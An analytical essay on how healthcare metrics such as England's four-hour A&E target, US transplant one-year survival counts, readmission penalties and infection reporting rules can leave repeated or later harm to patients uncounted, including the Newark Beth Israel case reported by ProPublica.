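All of this is consistent with hospitals losing interest in patients after four hours, but also with a shortage of beds. An 85-year-old may wait longer because the patient is harder to place and finding a bed sooner would no longer improve the four-hour count, or because the wards that look after frail people are full.

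### Full wards

The case for the second explanation is strong. Between 2011-12 and 2025-26, the number of A&E patients needing a bed rose from 3.7 million to 4.8 million, while general hospital beds fell from about 106,000 to 103,000, according to the National Audit Office. Average occupancy rose from 87% to 92%. In April 2026, patients well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of all days spent in hospital beds. According to NHS England's analysis, the NHS might meet the 95% four-hour target again if it had 115,000 to 120,000 beds.

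Even RCEM, which blames the 78% goal, attributes much of the problem to a lack of free beds. It points out that admissions through major A&E departments rose by only about 16,000 between 2019 and 2024, while 12-hour waits rose by 1.2 million. More patients needing admission can't explain a difference that large. RCEM mainly blames delays in discharging patients. On any given day in 2024, about 12,600 beds held someone who was fit to leave but had nowhere suitable to go.

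The timing also makes full wards the likelier cause of the rise in 12-hour waits. The four-hour target has not measured anything after the fourth hour since 2004, yet 12-hour waits were fairly rare for most of that time. The lower goals cannot have caused the rise either, because NHS England announced the first of them in January 2023, and 10.4% of patients were already waiting 12 hours by that March. A year later the figure was 10.1%.

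A shortage of beds determines how long patients wait in total, but staff still decide which patients wait. Suppose ten beds become free during an evening when 20 patients need one. Staff can give them to the ten sickest patients or to the ten closest to breaching the four-hour limit, and the wards will be equally full either way. The metric matters because there aren't enough beds. It may have had little influence on the order while breaches were rare and a great deal once a quarter of patients were past the limit, even though the target hadn't changed.

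The two explanations make different predictions about this order. To test them, a researcher would need to know, each time a bed became free, who was waiting, how ill they were, how long they had waited and who got the bed. The researcher could then compare equally ill patients who needed the same kind of bed. If staff ignored the metric, a patient's chance of getting the next bed should not drop after four hours. If the metric matters, the chance should climb towards four hours and then fall. Hospitals with electronic bed-management systems probably hold most of this information, but nobody appears to have published the analysis. The audit office, RCEM and the Nuffield Trust report how many patients waited, but not the order in which they got beds.

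### The 14 trusts that dropped the target

Another way to separate the explanations is to change the metric without changing the number of beds. England came close to doing this by accident in May 2019, when, according to NHS England's *Publication of May AE data* (2019), 14 hospital trusts began testing a set of new measures, the main one at first being the average time that patients spent in A&E. An average has no cutoff, so an extra hour raises it by the same amount whether a patient has already waited two hours or seven. If the four-hour limit had been causing hospitals to neglect patients who had passed it, those patients should have done better at the 14 trusts than elsewhere.

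The trial trusts seem to have done worse than the others. HSJ compared May to August 2019 with the same months of 2022 and found that the median wait for admitted patients rose by about 2 hours 40 minutes at the trial trusts and by just over two hours elsewhere. The trial trusts had started with shorter waits than the national average. NHS England's *Impact of CRS on national AE timeseries* (2023) records 168,000 attendances under four hours and 79,700 over at these trusts in June 2023, when they returned to the national statistics. About 68% were therefore on time, compared with a national average of 72% for 2023/24.

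This evidence is limited because NHS England chose the trusts, the pandemic fell in the middle of the comparison, and most of the "before" months came after the trial had begun. A median is also a poor measure of the longest waits.

Nuffield Trust researchers warned that waits were likely to rise because the new metric, average waiting time, had no target level at first. The 14 trusts may therefore have faced less pressure overall. An average also gives a hospital no special reason to help patients with long waits, since saving an hour on an easier patient lowers it just as much. The King's Fund illustrated this with four fictional departments that had very different patterns of waits but the same average of 173 minutes.

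Better data might have answered some of these questions, but The Independent reported that RCEM, the Nuffield Trust and the King's Fund were worried that the trial results hadn't been published. Ministers later dropped the plan to replace the target.

Still, the result suggests that the four-hour limit may help even patients who miss it, perhaps because wards free up beds sooner to meet it. This counts against the view that the limit is mainly a way of abandoning late patients. The metric could plausibly have made late patients wait longer, but nobody has yet shown that it has. Full wards explain much more of the rise in 12-hour waits.

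### A second limit at 12 hours

NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care plan 2025/26* (2025) sets the first numerical goal for 12-hour waits, which is that fewer than 10% of patients should wait that long to leave the department. The wait is measured from arrival, whereas the older 12-hour count starts at the decision to admit.

The 12-hour backstop gives hospitals a reason to hurry for a patient who has already waited eight hours. But 10.4% of patients waited more than 12 hours in 2024/25, so the NHS needed only a slight improvement to meet its goal for 2025/26, and the National Audit Office confirms that it did. A hospital can still let nearly one patient in ten wait more than 12 hours, and the target gives it no reason to hurry for them after that. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine wants a limit of 2%.

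In its documents, NHS England calls for "zero tolerance" of waits over 24 hours. Yet it told the auditors that it doesn't use its 24-hour data in routine national reporting, because it doubts their quality. Without that reporting, the 24-hour limit is unlikely to put much pressure on hospitals.

### Paying for shorter waits

NHS England also offered trusts a share of £150 million for buildings and equipment if they averaged 80% on the four-hour measure from January to March 2024 and took over patients from ambulances quickly (*Urgent and emergency care winter incentive*, 2023). The criteria did not include long waits inside A&E.

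The 2024/25 scheme, also worth £150 million, was the first to pay for 12-hour results. Boothman and colleagues set out its categories for trusts:

- Four-hour performance over the whole year: the ten best trusts and the ten most improved.
- 12-hour waits over the whole year: the ten trusts with the fewest and the 20 most improved.
- Four-hour performance in March 2025 alone: the ten best, who had to exceed 78%, and the ten most improved since March 2024.

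A further category rewarded regional health boards for faster ambulances.

A late push could greatly improve a trust's result in the March category but do little for its whole-year results, because eleven months of those were already fixed by March. One trust went from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March. That rise of 21.3 percentage points was more than spring usually brings, and major departments nationally gained 2.5 points.

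Three trusts that had surged into the March top ten dropped out of it in April, losing between 2.3 and 7.1 points. The trust with the largest gain had the steepest decline over the following months. Some of the 12-hour results reversed too. At one trust in the most-improved group, the share of patients waiting 12 hours rose from 12.9% in March to 21.3% in June.

The effect is hard to see nationally. The 12-hour share in major departments fell by 1.6 points between February and March 2025, compared with one point in the same weeks of 2024, when there was no payment for reducing it. The share then rose in April 2025, whereas it had kept falling in April 2024. Boothman and colleagues conclude that the national gains look coincidental, though they suspect that some trusts were gaming the March deadline. Both could be true, because gaming by a few trusts would barely change the national figure.

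One clinician in a department that improved sharply described managers pressing wards to send patients home, an extra porter, an operations manager who stayed in A&E until ten at night, and a surgical unit that took patients sooner. Patients began reaching the adult wards within four hours for the first time in months. None of these changes was expensive. This weakens the full-wards explanation a little, because how full the wards are depends partly on how a hospital chooses to run them, and managers who care enough about the score can sometimes find beds. However, a month of intense effort doesn't prove that staff could keep it up all year.

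The scheme also left the original incentive in place. A trust could ignore the 12-hour categories, concentrate on quick patients and win a four-hour award while other patients waited all night for a bed. Boothman and colleagues propose making the four-hour awards conditional on 12-hour waits, so that a trust could no longer win one by neglecting patients with long waits. They would also judge trusts over quarters and years instead of single months, which should reduce the reward for a brief surge in performance.

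Their other condition, which would disqualify any hospital with a wait of 24 hours or more, is harder to defend. If there are over 500,000 such waits a year across the roughly 120 trusts with major departments, the average trust has about 11 a day. It would lose its chance of an award on the first day of the year, and further 24-hour waits would not affect its eligibility.

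## What happens to patients when a survival count closes?

The survival count for organ transplants in the United States closed one year after the operation, and every patient still alive then was counted as a success.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set quality standards for transplant programmes in 2007. It compared the share of patients alive after one year with the share its formula predicted. A programme that fell too far short could face an audit, and if the audit found serious problems, CMS could stop paying for its transplants. Many private insurers pay only for operations at Medicare-approved programmes, so a programme could lose most of its income. Hospitals charged about $1.4 million for a heart transplant at the time.

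ProPublica reported in October 2019 that more than 20 programmes had lost Medicare funding in the previous decade after CMS found deficiencies, and that most of them had closed. Another 40 had signed a Systems Improvement Agreement, which let them keep the funding while they fixed the problems. One transplant consultant thought $2 million was a low estimate of what such an agreement costs a hospital.

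### Newark Beth Israel

Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey had one of the 20 busiest heart transplant programmes in the country. In 2018 it gave 38 people new hearts, and six of them died within a year. Its one-year survival rate was 84.2%, compared with a recent national figure of 91.5%. At the national rate, about three of the 38 would have died. A seventh death within a year would have lowered the hospital's rate to 81.6%.

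The team expected the seventh to be Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran and former truck driver. He suffered brain damage during his transplant on 21 September 2018 and never woke up. ProPublica obtained recordings of staff meetings about him. In April 2019 Mark Zucker, the programme's director, said they had to "keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", because the national transplant registry's next report was due then. He also warned staff not to offer the family palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of survival, until September, when the year would be up. He called this "very unethical". When a colleague asked whether the family had requested an end to treatment, Zucker said the team had refused them nothing, and added, "We just haven't raised withdrawing it."

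Moving Young elsewhere could also have lowered the survival rate. In another recording, which ProPublica published later, Zucker predicted that a rehabilitation centre would give Young a do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction not to restart a patient's heart if it stops, and said this would be "a problem for us". So Young stayed, and in July Zucker told the team that the hospital's administrators had decided "to house this man indefinitely so that he doesn't become a mortality".

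The hospital bills insurers only when a patient leaves, so until then it was paying for Young's care. Intensive care costs more than $3,000 a day, according to an older estimate. At that rate, the five months from the April meeting to the anniversary would cost nearly half a million dollars, about a quarter of the $2 million that Zucker expected to spend on an improvement agreement.

ProPublica found that the one-year anniversary appeared to have shaped the care of at least three other patients. Yosry Awad came in for a routine heart biopsy two weeks before his anniversary, and the team admitted him to treat high pressure in his heart. He hoped to spend the holiday weekend before the anniversary at home, and three people familiar with the case said he no longer had a medical reason to stay by then. According to his medical record, he would remain "through 5/27 to hit his one year anniversary".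 At the next meeting, one cardiologist offered congratulations on the year, and another called out "Discharge!" Awad believed the hospital had kept him because of his blood pressure, and he was grateful for his new heart.

A patient who had received both a heart and a kidney also stayed until the anniversary, according to two staff members, and went home the following Monday. Margarita Camacho, the surgeon who performed most of the heart transplants, described an earlier case at a meeting in May 2019. The first lung recipient after the lung programme reopened had stayed in the hospital until day 366, then went to a rehabilitation centre and died the same day.

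### The incentive on each side of the anniversary

One death among the 38 patients before the anniversary lowered the survival rate by 2.6 percentage points, but a death after it did not change the rate. Pain, infection or months in a vegetative state did not affect the rate at any time.

The incentive to keep a dying patient alive also grows as the date approaches. Suppose a patient in intensive care has a 1% chance of dying each day, and would certainly die before the anniversary if the family chose comfort care. With 160 days to go, about where Young stood in April, the chance of reaching the date is

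$$0.99^{160} \approx 0.20,$$

so continuing treatment raises the programme's expected survival rate by about 0.5 points. With 14 days to go, the chance is 87% and the gain is 2.3 points. The day after the anniversary, the gain is zero. A&E departments in England face a similar rise and fall around the four-hour limit, except that there the patient has an interest in the hurry.

The metric therefore rewarded keeping the family uninformed about comfort care, because doing so raised the expected score. Lapses that could hurt Young or his family without threatening his survival were free, because they did not affect the score. Staff had treated him for a dangerous fungal infection by early March, but his sister Andrea, who was responsible for his medical decisions, said she learned of it only in late May, from a social worker. She also said it took four months to get anybody to cut his toenails.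 The survival rate gave staff no reason to do better, but hospitals neglect such things even without a metric, and nothing in the recordings ties these lapses to the score.

Once the year is up, the patient is in much the same position as patient B after the four-hour limit, except that the recorded outcome is a success. Sending a fragile patient to rehabilitation puts the programme's score at risk on day 364 but not on day 366.

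### What the recordings prove

The recordings are unusually good evidence of motive. Researchers who study gaming usually have to infer motive from bunching in the data. Here the programme's director stated the plan, gave the survival rate as the reason and said he doubted it was ethical. He justified it by saying that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". That argument has some force, because Newark operated on older and sicker patients than nearby programmes, including some whom other hospitals had turned down. But it holds only if the programme deserved to stay open as it was, which a CMS audit would have examined.

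They are much weaker evidence about care after the date. Three days before the anniversary, a cardiologist and a social worker told Young's sister that he was stable enough to consider a long-term care facility. He was still in the hospital that December, and ProPublica later reported that he died on 12 September 2022, almost three years after the anniversary. His survival doesn't show that staff would have looked after him equally well unobserved, because the story appeared only 12 days after the anniversary and investigators soon followed. The lung recipient's case fits the prediction of neglect better, but Camacho's brief recollection doesn't establish how ill the patient was, who chose the date of the transfer or whether another week in the hospital would have helped.

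It is also unclear whether an honest conversation would have changed Young's treatment. When his sister finally considered the options, she was thinking about a DNR order but wasn't ready to decide on hospice care. But the team certainly denied the family the chance to decide.

The hospital replied that selected portions of long medical discussions "may distort the intent of conversations", and that its programme had always met the requirements for funding and certification. It placed Zucker on leave, and he left about a year later by mutual agreement. By then, according to ProPublica, lawyers hired by the hospital had concluded that concerns about survival rates had not affected Young's care after the transplant, and that the care was not unethical. Young's bedside treatment may have met the usual standard, but the lawyers' conclusion is hard to reconcile with Zucker's own account of why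 nobody should mention comfort care, unless "care" excludes what doctors tell the family.

Federal inspectors reached a harsher view in December 2019. ProPublica reported that they found doctors had written "overall prognosis is poor" in the record of a patient whose details matched Young's, but found no evidence that anybody had told the next of kin. They also said the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious level of violation. This finding concerned surgical safety, not the survival rate. The hospital had repeatedly investigated botched operations, recommended changes and failed to make them. Two heart patients had suffered brain damage in the spring of 2018, before Young's operation that September. After each case the hospital recommended a review of its blood pressure equipment, but inspectors found no sign that one took place.

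The hospital disputed the designation, said the inspectors lacked the expertise to judge the causes, and maintained that staff had kept Young's family informed. It also submitted changes that led officials to lift the designation within days. Still, if the inspectors were right, the low survival rate reflected real problems in the operating room, and the team was trying to keep the rate from falling further.

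Young's sister later sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice. The suit alleges that very low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage, and that the hospital had not followed its own recommendation, made a month earlier, to measure blood pressure more often. The hospital declined to discuss the details because of the lawsuit. ProPublica also reported that one-year survival at Newark was again below the national average for transplants between January 2021 and June 2023.

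### Do deaths rise after the date at other hospitals?

Some people in the field think Newark was unusual only in being recorded. David Weill, a former director of Stanford's heart-lung transplant programme, told ProPublica that "the 365-day problem is real" and that every transplant doctor keeps an eye on it. In other heart surgery, the usual cutoff is day 30. A nurse practitioner with over 20 years' experience described families who heard that it was "too soon" for a DNR order until day 30, after which doctors encouraged one.

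If many hospitals postpone deaths in this way, deaths should dip just before the date and jump just after it. Among American heart, liver and lung recipients, deaths did not fall significantly just before day 365 or rise in the following two weeks. The death rate among lung recipients was about a third higher in the 30 days after the date, but the plausible range for that increase was 3% to 72%. A result this marginal could easily be chance when researchers test several organs and periods.

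A steady one-year survival rate can also hide later deaths. In 2005 a new system for allocating donor lungs gave more of them to older and sicker patients. One-year survival barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.1%, according to an abstract listed by Stanford Health Care. The researchers, Weill among them, worried that the emphasis on one-year survival might be keeping that rate up while longer-term survival got worse. Better care in the first year could also explain the steady rate.

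The best-known positive result comes from *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery* (Maxwell, Wong and colleagues, 2014), which examined 595,089 hospital admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009. The researchers calculated the risk of dying in hospital on each day after the operation, then fitted line segments to the daily risks, using the data to estimate where the trend changed. It changed at day 6, when routine patients have mostly recovered and those with complications remain, and again at day 30, when deaths rose abruptly. The researchers found no clear biological reason for the rise at day 30 and suggested that doctors might be responding to the 30-day benchmark.

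The 95% confidence interval for the timing of that rise runs from day 20 to day 35, so the rise may have begun well before the date that is supposed to explain it. Patients still in hospital a month after heart surgery are also very ill, and the mix of such patients changes daily as others go home or die. In an interview, *Treat the patient or the data point?* (2014), Maxwell said that "we have only proven the pattern". He suspected that pressure from the benchmark may influence when doctors talk to a family about ending treatment, perhaps without the doctors being fully aware of it.

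Two later studies found no such rise. Hua and colleagues (2017) studied coronary bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts to see whether public reporting of 30-day deaths delayed the withdrawal of life support. They found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, examined 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 hospitals in 2010 and 2011, comparing each hospital's daily death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35. No hospital had a statistically significant increase.

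This null result is much weaker than its sample size suggests. The test ranks a hospital's ten daily death rates from lowest to highest and checks whether the later days rank higher. The strongest possible result is that all five later days had higher death rates than all five earlier ones. There are 252 ways to divide ten days into two groups of five, so chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, 2 times in 252, a probability of about 0.008. But because Qiu and colleagues were testing 158 hospitals, they counted a result as significant only if that probability was 0.00029 or less. If they ran the test as they describe it, no hospital could have met that threshold, whatever its death rates. The remaining evidence is a survival curve for all the hospitals together, which shows no dramatic drop around day 30 when judged by eye.

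All of these studies would also miss most of what happened in Newark. Young and Awad lived past their anniversaries, so neither would have added to a jump in deaths after day 365. Of the patients ProPublica described, only the lung recipient would have. The studies are evidence against a widespread habit of ending life support as soon as the date passes, but they reveal little about whether doctors delay conversations, discourage DNR orders or keep patients in hospital for the sake of the score.

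In a survey that comes closer to those decisions, Schwarze and colleagues asked 912 American surgeons in 2010 about an imaginary patient who had a stroke during a high-risk operation and asked a week later to come off life support. Their paper, which the National Quality Forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters* reproduces, reports that 63% of the surgeons would probably refuse. Similar shares of those who would withdraw support (25%) and those who wouldn't (27%) said that the effect on their performance measures mattered to the decision. Optimism about the patient's future differed much more (62% and 79%). Surgeons were also less willing to withdraw support when their own error had caused the stroke. They may not admit, or notice, that a metric influences them, but the survey suggests that many would resist letting a patient die a week after surgery even if nobody measured their outcomes.

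### A count that stays open until the patient leaves

The letters were part of a dispute over two measures of death after coronary bypass surgery. The National Quality Forum, which reviews American measures of health care quality, had endorsed both. Doctors who wanted the endorsements withdrawn argued that surgeons could keep patients alive until day 31 and then switch them to comfort care. One of these doctors reported that surgeons had told palliative care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery".

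*Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) sets out the replies. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons pointed out that its measure counts every death within 30 days, wherever it happens, and every death before discharge, however late. A surgeon therefore gains nothing by waiting until day 31 to withdraw life support from a patient who is still in the hospital. CMS's measure stopped counting deaths at 30 days for all patients. Its developers preferred a standard period because hospitals differ in how easily they can move patients to other facilities.

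The surgeons' rule removes the incentive to wait for a particular day, but it makes discharge matter more. After day 30, a patient's death counts only if it happens before discharge, so a death an hour after reaching a rehabilitation centre is left out. A similar rule with a one-year limit would still have missed the Newark lung recipient.

A longer count also does nothing for a family that wants to stop treatment. One of the letters described a patient with no prospect of a good recovery who moves to comfort care on day 10 and dies peacefully on day 11. The writer considered this a sign of good surgical care, yet both measures count it as a failure. Keeping the count open longer protects patients from neglect for longer, but it also extends the period in which respecting such a choice counts against the surgeon. Excluding patients who choose comfort care would solve that problem, but hospitals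 could then relabel failing cases as comfort care.

Counting deaths over a longer period may not change which hospitals look good. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*, compared death rates at 30 and 90 days after bypass surgery in New York between 2008 and 2014 and reached the same assessment with both. So if hospitals were delaying deaths past day 30, they did so either rarely or to a similar extent.

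### Splitting the year

CMS responded by reducing the consequences of the one-year metric. In September 2019 it finalised a rule that no longer requires transplant programmes to submit outcome data to qualify for Medicare payments. The rule took effect in November, two months after Young's anniversary. It removed much of the threat that Zucker had described, but it also weakened the pressure to prevent avoidable deaths. The registry continued to publish one-year survival rates, and CMS said it would still monitor quality and investigate complaints.

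The national transplant network reviews programmes separately. It now uses one measure for the first 90 days after a transplant and another, covering only patients who got that far, for the rest of the first year. According to SRTR, the network flags an adult programme if its failure rate over two and a half years is more than 1.75 times the expected rate on either measure. For most organs, failure means that the transplanted organ stopped working or the patient died. The network also flags programmes that accept far fewer donor organs than expected, which makes it riskier for a programme to protect its survival rate by turning down difficult transplants.

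If a programme has had so many early deaths that it is certain to fail a single one-year measure, and the consequences don't grow with the size of the failure, deaths in months four to twelve bring it no further penalty. Splitting the year gives those months a separate measure, so later deaths can still affect the programme's results. The programme also can't avoid having a death counted against it by keeping a dying patient alive until day 91, because the patient then enters the later measure and can still count as a failure there.

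But the split can make a patient like Young matter even more to the score. Suppose a programme is expected to have nine failures over the period, five in the first 90 days and four later, but has five early failures and seven late ones. As a plain ratio, its later result is 7/4, or 1.75, which is just acceptable. One more late failure would raise this to 2.0 and the network would flag the programme, although over the whole year it would have had 13 failures against nine expected, or only 1.44. Young was alive but unconscious at 90 days, so his death before the anniversary would have counted only in the later measure, where each death raises the ratio more than it would over the whole year because fewer are expected.

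Neither measure includes suffering or whether the family had a say in the treatment. Both end after one year, so the lung recipient who died on day 366 would count as a success on each.

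## Which other hospital counting rules let repeated harm go uncounted?

The one-year survival count for transplants stops on a set date. Other counts stop after the first bad event, once the penalty reaches its maximum, or when someone labels the patient a certain way.

### Coming back to hospital twice

Medicare checks whether patients have an unplanned return to any acute care hospital within 30 days of a stay for heart failure. The National Quality Forum's 2020 specification, *Measure 0330*, records the result as a yes or no for each stay, so two returns within the 30 days count as one. A related measure for clinicians has the same rule in its 2026 text, as reproduced by the software vendor MDinteractive.

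Suppose three hospitals each send home 100 heart failure patients.

| Hospital | Patients who return | Returns by each of them | Total returns | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20% |
| South | 20 | 3 | 60 | 20% |
| East | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30% |

East has the worst rate, although South's patients returned twice as often in total. Medicare then adjusts the rates for how ill the patients were, but the adjustment can't include returns that the count left out.

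A second return usually doesn't affect the score, because the first one usually doesn't start a new 30-day count. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023), a set of answers from a Medicare contractor, explains that a stay can't start a count if it begins within 30 days of discharge from another stay that did, for the same measure. Suppose a patient goes home on day 0, returns with heart failure on day 5 and goes home again on day 9. A return on day 20 adds nothing, because the patient already counts as readmitted. A return on day 35 is too late to count against the original stay, and the stay that ended on day 9 has no count of its own. The heart failure score therefore doesn't depend on how well the hospital prepares the patient for the second discharge, even though the first one failed.

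The gap is narrower when the patient comes back with a different illness. A stay for pneumonia on day 5, for example, can start a count under the separate pneumonia measure. Bypass surgery also has its own rule for repeat operations.

There is a good reason for not starting a new count each time. Under the National Quality Forum specification, a single stay shouldn't be both a readmission and the start of another count. Otherwise the stay that began on day 5 would count against the discharge on day 0 and also start its own count, making the return on day 20 a second failure. A few patients in steep decline could then dominate a small hospital's results.

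Medicare's ordinary payments make the gap more worrying. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) describes a system that pays a hospital once per stay, based mainly on the diagnosis and treatment. The hospital is therefore usually paid again when a patient comes back. The readmission penalty offsets this for the first return, but not for the second.

The rules don't show whether hospitals act on this. Staff preparing a patient to go home would have to notice that a return after this discharge wouldn't be counted, and many probably don't know the rule. A researcher could check whether repeat returns fell less than first returns after the penalties began in October 2012, using illnesses outside the programme as a comparison. If hospitals got better at discharging everybody, both should have fallen.

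A patient who dies at home after discharge can't be readmitted, so an early death looks like a success on a readmission measure. According to CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2025), the experts advising on a new measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had its developers examine this problem. For heart failure and several other conditions, Medicare addresses this by scoring deaths within 30 days in a separate payment programme.

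CMS also has Excess Days in Acute Care measures for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and will add one for diabetes. They count days back in acute care, so a second return makes the result worse. But they belong to a programme that cuts a hospital's payments for failing to submit data, not for bad results. The sepsis measure will join the penalty programme in fiscal year 2030. It will probably treat repeat returns as the existing readmission measures do, because its developers set out to align it with them.

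### Two infections in one report

The US infection rulebook has a similar effect for patients who are still in hospital. After a patient's first infection, hospitals do not report another infection of the same type during a 14-day period that starts with the day of the first infection as day 1.

The CDC gives the example of a patient whose urine grows *E. coli* on hospital day 4. On day 12 the patient has a fever, and the urine grows a different bacterium, *S. aureus*. The hospital adds the new bacterium to the existing report, and the total stays at one. The 14-day period runs through day 17, so the same finding on day 18 could have been counted as a second infection.

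The main argument for the rule is that hospitals don't have to decide whether the day-12 result is a new infection or a continuation of the old one. Doctors could reasonably disagree about that, and CDC wants definitions that leave less to judgement. If each hospital decided for itself, those that most readily called a result a continuation would report the lowest infection rates.

Another CDC example has more serious consequences. A patient without a catheter (a tube that drains the bladder) gets a urinary infection on day 4. Staff insert a catheter on day 5. On day 8 the patient has a temperature of 39°C and a new bacterium in the urine. The hospital adds the bacterium to its report of the day-4 infection, which is still classified as unrelated to a catheter.

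CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* bases Medicare penalties for hospitals partly on catheter-associated urinary infections. The day-4 infection doesn't count towards that measure, and it also prevents the day-8 infection from counting. During those two weeks, careless handling of this patient's catheter can't add a urinary infection to the count used for penalties.

An infection that the patient already had on arrival also starts the 14-day period, if it meets the full definition. A hospital can therefore benefit from testing patients early. If it records a urinary infection on day 1, a catheter-related urinary infection on day 10 goes into the same report, and neither counts against the hospital. Early testing can also be medically justified, so frequent early testing wouldn't prove that a hospital was protecting its score.

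An infection can also spread and become more dangerous without counting as a new event. Suppose the *E. coli* from day 4 turns up in the patient's blood on day 10. Because the bacteria match, CDC classes the blood infection as secondary to the urinary one, and the hospital records it within the original report. If they didn't match, the hospital would have to investigate a separate bloodstream infection. The rule is a reasonable way to describe one illness that has spread, but a hospital that lets the illness spread doesn't see its event count rise.

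For infections of the heart's lining, the period covered by one report lasts for the rest of the patient's stay. In 2026 CDC applied the same rule to bone infections, which can take a long time to diagnose and treat. A patient who stays three months could have several episodes under one report. But neither type of infection has its own measure in the penalty programme, so the longer period probably has little direct effect on a hospital's income.

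The 14-day rule in this part of the manual covers only two of the programme's five infection measures, those for catheter-associated urinary infections and for bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that deliver drugs into large veins). Surgical infections and infections that hospitals identify from laboratory results have separate rules.

A hospital also has a financial reason to prevent the second infection, even if it isn't counted. Medicare usually makes one payment for the whole stay, so extra days of treatment tend to cost the hospital money. A second readmission, by contrast, brings in another payment. Neglect therefore seems less likely with repeat infections than with repeat readmissions, although the manual contains no evidence about how hospitals behave.

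### A hospital already at the cap

Medicare penalizes hospitals for readmissions by cutting their payments by a percentage. CMS compares each hospital's predicted readmission rate with its expected rate for six conditions and procedures, then combines the results into a weighted average. The resulting cut applies to base payments for all the hospital's Medicare stays, not just those for the six conditions and procedures, but it can't exceed 3%.

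Suppose a hospital receives $100 million in base payments, and each extra readmission would add $20,000 to its penalty.

- If its penalty stands at 2.9%, or $2.9 million, the next five readmissions cost it $20,000 each and bring it to the cap. The sixth adds nothing.
- If the formula would produce a 3.4% cut without the cap, the hospital pays $3 million instead of $3.4 million. It would have to prevent 20 readmissions just to get back to the cap, and only the 21st would save it any money.

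The second hospital faces no extra penalty for further harm, and it also has a financial reason not to prevent it. Preventing readmissions costs money, for nurses who telephone patients at home or for earlier follow-up appointments, and a small improvement doesn't reduce that year's penalty.

Few hospitals have been in this position. A table in *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, shows that 8% of hospitals received the maximum penalty in fiscal year 2013, when the cap was 1%. The share fell to 0.6% the next year, when the cap rose to 2%, and was between 1.1% and 1.8% over the following three years, when the cap was 3%. The drop shows how much the size of a cap affects the number of hospitals that face no added penalty for further harm. It doesn't show that hospitals improved, because raising the cap automatically moves some hospitals below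 it.

More recent figures also suggest that few hospitals lose the full 3%. Becker's Hospital Review, in *More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*, reported preliminary data showing that 8.1% of hospitals would lose 1% or more in fiscal year 2026. The share losing the full 3% can be no larger than that and is probably much smaller.

In the same figures, 21.8% of hospitals would have no penalty. A hospital well inside that group also loses nothing from one more readmission, because the penalty can't fall below zero. So the penalty is probably flat for many more hospitals at the good end than at the bad end. This is less alarming, since these hospitals have fewer excess readmissions and would start to lose money if they did enough further harm.

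The cap protects hospitals from losing so much money that they can't care for their remaining patients. Researchers could test whether it also makes hospitals try less to reduce readmissions by studying the 8% that, according to KFF, reached the 1% cap in 2013. If the cap had discouraged them, their readmissions should have fallen faster once it rose. Hospitals with extremely bad results in one year tend to have better results the next anyway, so researchers would need to account for that.

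### The worst quarter

The programme for hospital-acquired conditions has a penalty that does not increase with further harm. CMS gives each hospital a total score based on the five infection measures and a group of other complications, including bedsores, falls that break bones, and sepsis after surgery. Hospitals that score worse than the 75th percentile lose 1% of their Medicare payments, and the rest lose nothing.

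This cut applies to more of a hospital's payments than the readmissions cut does. According to the California Hospital Association (2026), it also applies to money for buildings and equipment, for teaching, and for treating many poor patients. A hospital with $100 million in affected payments loses $1 million whether it barely falls into the worst quarter or has the worst score in the country.

What another infection costs depends on how much it changes the hospital's chance of landing there.

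| Hospital's position | Chance of penalty now | Chance after one more infection | Expected cost of that infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely outside | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Near the line | 40% | 45% | $50,000 |
| Almost sure to be inside | 98% | 98.2% | $2,000 |
| Certain to be inside | 100% | 100% | $0 |

The programme gives a hospital near the penalty threshold 25 times as much incentive to prevent an infection as one that is almost sure to be penalised, though the infection hurts the patient just as much. The incentive is weakest for hospitals with the very best and the very worst records.

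A hospital may know that its infection rate is bad, but it can rarely be sure that it will rank in the worst quarter, because that depends on how other hospitals perform. This uncertainty helps patients, since any chance of escaping the penalty gives the hospital some reason to improve. But a hospital that has been far inside the worst quarter for years can guess with some confidence that it will rank there again.

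The scoring also has a smaller range in which further harm doesn't count. According to a guide on the website Brevy, the programme limits extreme results on each measure before combining them. This is meant to stop one freak result from deciding the whole score, which is sensible for a small hospital with few patients. But if a hospital's rate of surgical infections is already beyond the limit, a further increase doesn't worsen its total score, even if the hospital is close to the 75th percentile overall.

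A fixed penalty for a fixed share of hospitals is easy to predict and administer. Because a quarter of hospitals always lose money, even if all of them improve, the threshold doesn't become too easy over time. CMS left the programme unchanged for fiscal year 2027. The programme's rules give the worst hospitals little financial reason to improve slightly, but that doesn't show those hospitals have stopped trying.

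### Labels that take a patient out of the count

The way a discharge is labeled can keep later harm from being counted at all. The heart failure measure leaves out patients who go home against medical advice, because the hospital didn't get the chance to finish treating them or prepare them to leave. That reason is fair, but the exclusion means that what happens to these patients over the next 30 days doesn't affect the hospital's result on this measure, even though they may need a follow-up call more than anyone.

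If a patient's first return to the hospital is planned, a later unplanned return doesn't count under the National Quality Forum specification, because something during the planned stay might have caused it. Medicare limits the scope for abuse by applying fixed criteria to billing and administrative records. Under these criteria, a stay for an acute illness or a complication of care never counts as planned, even if the hospital labels it that way.

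Exclusions based on a diagnosis are harder to police. Medicare publishes the share of long-stay nursing home residents who receive antipsychotic drugs. Some homes have used these drugs to sedate residents with dementia, which raises those residents' risk of death. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for it.

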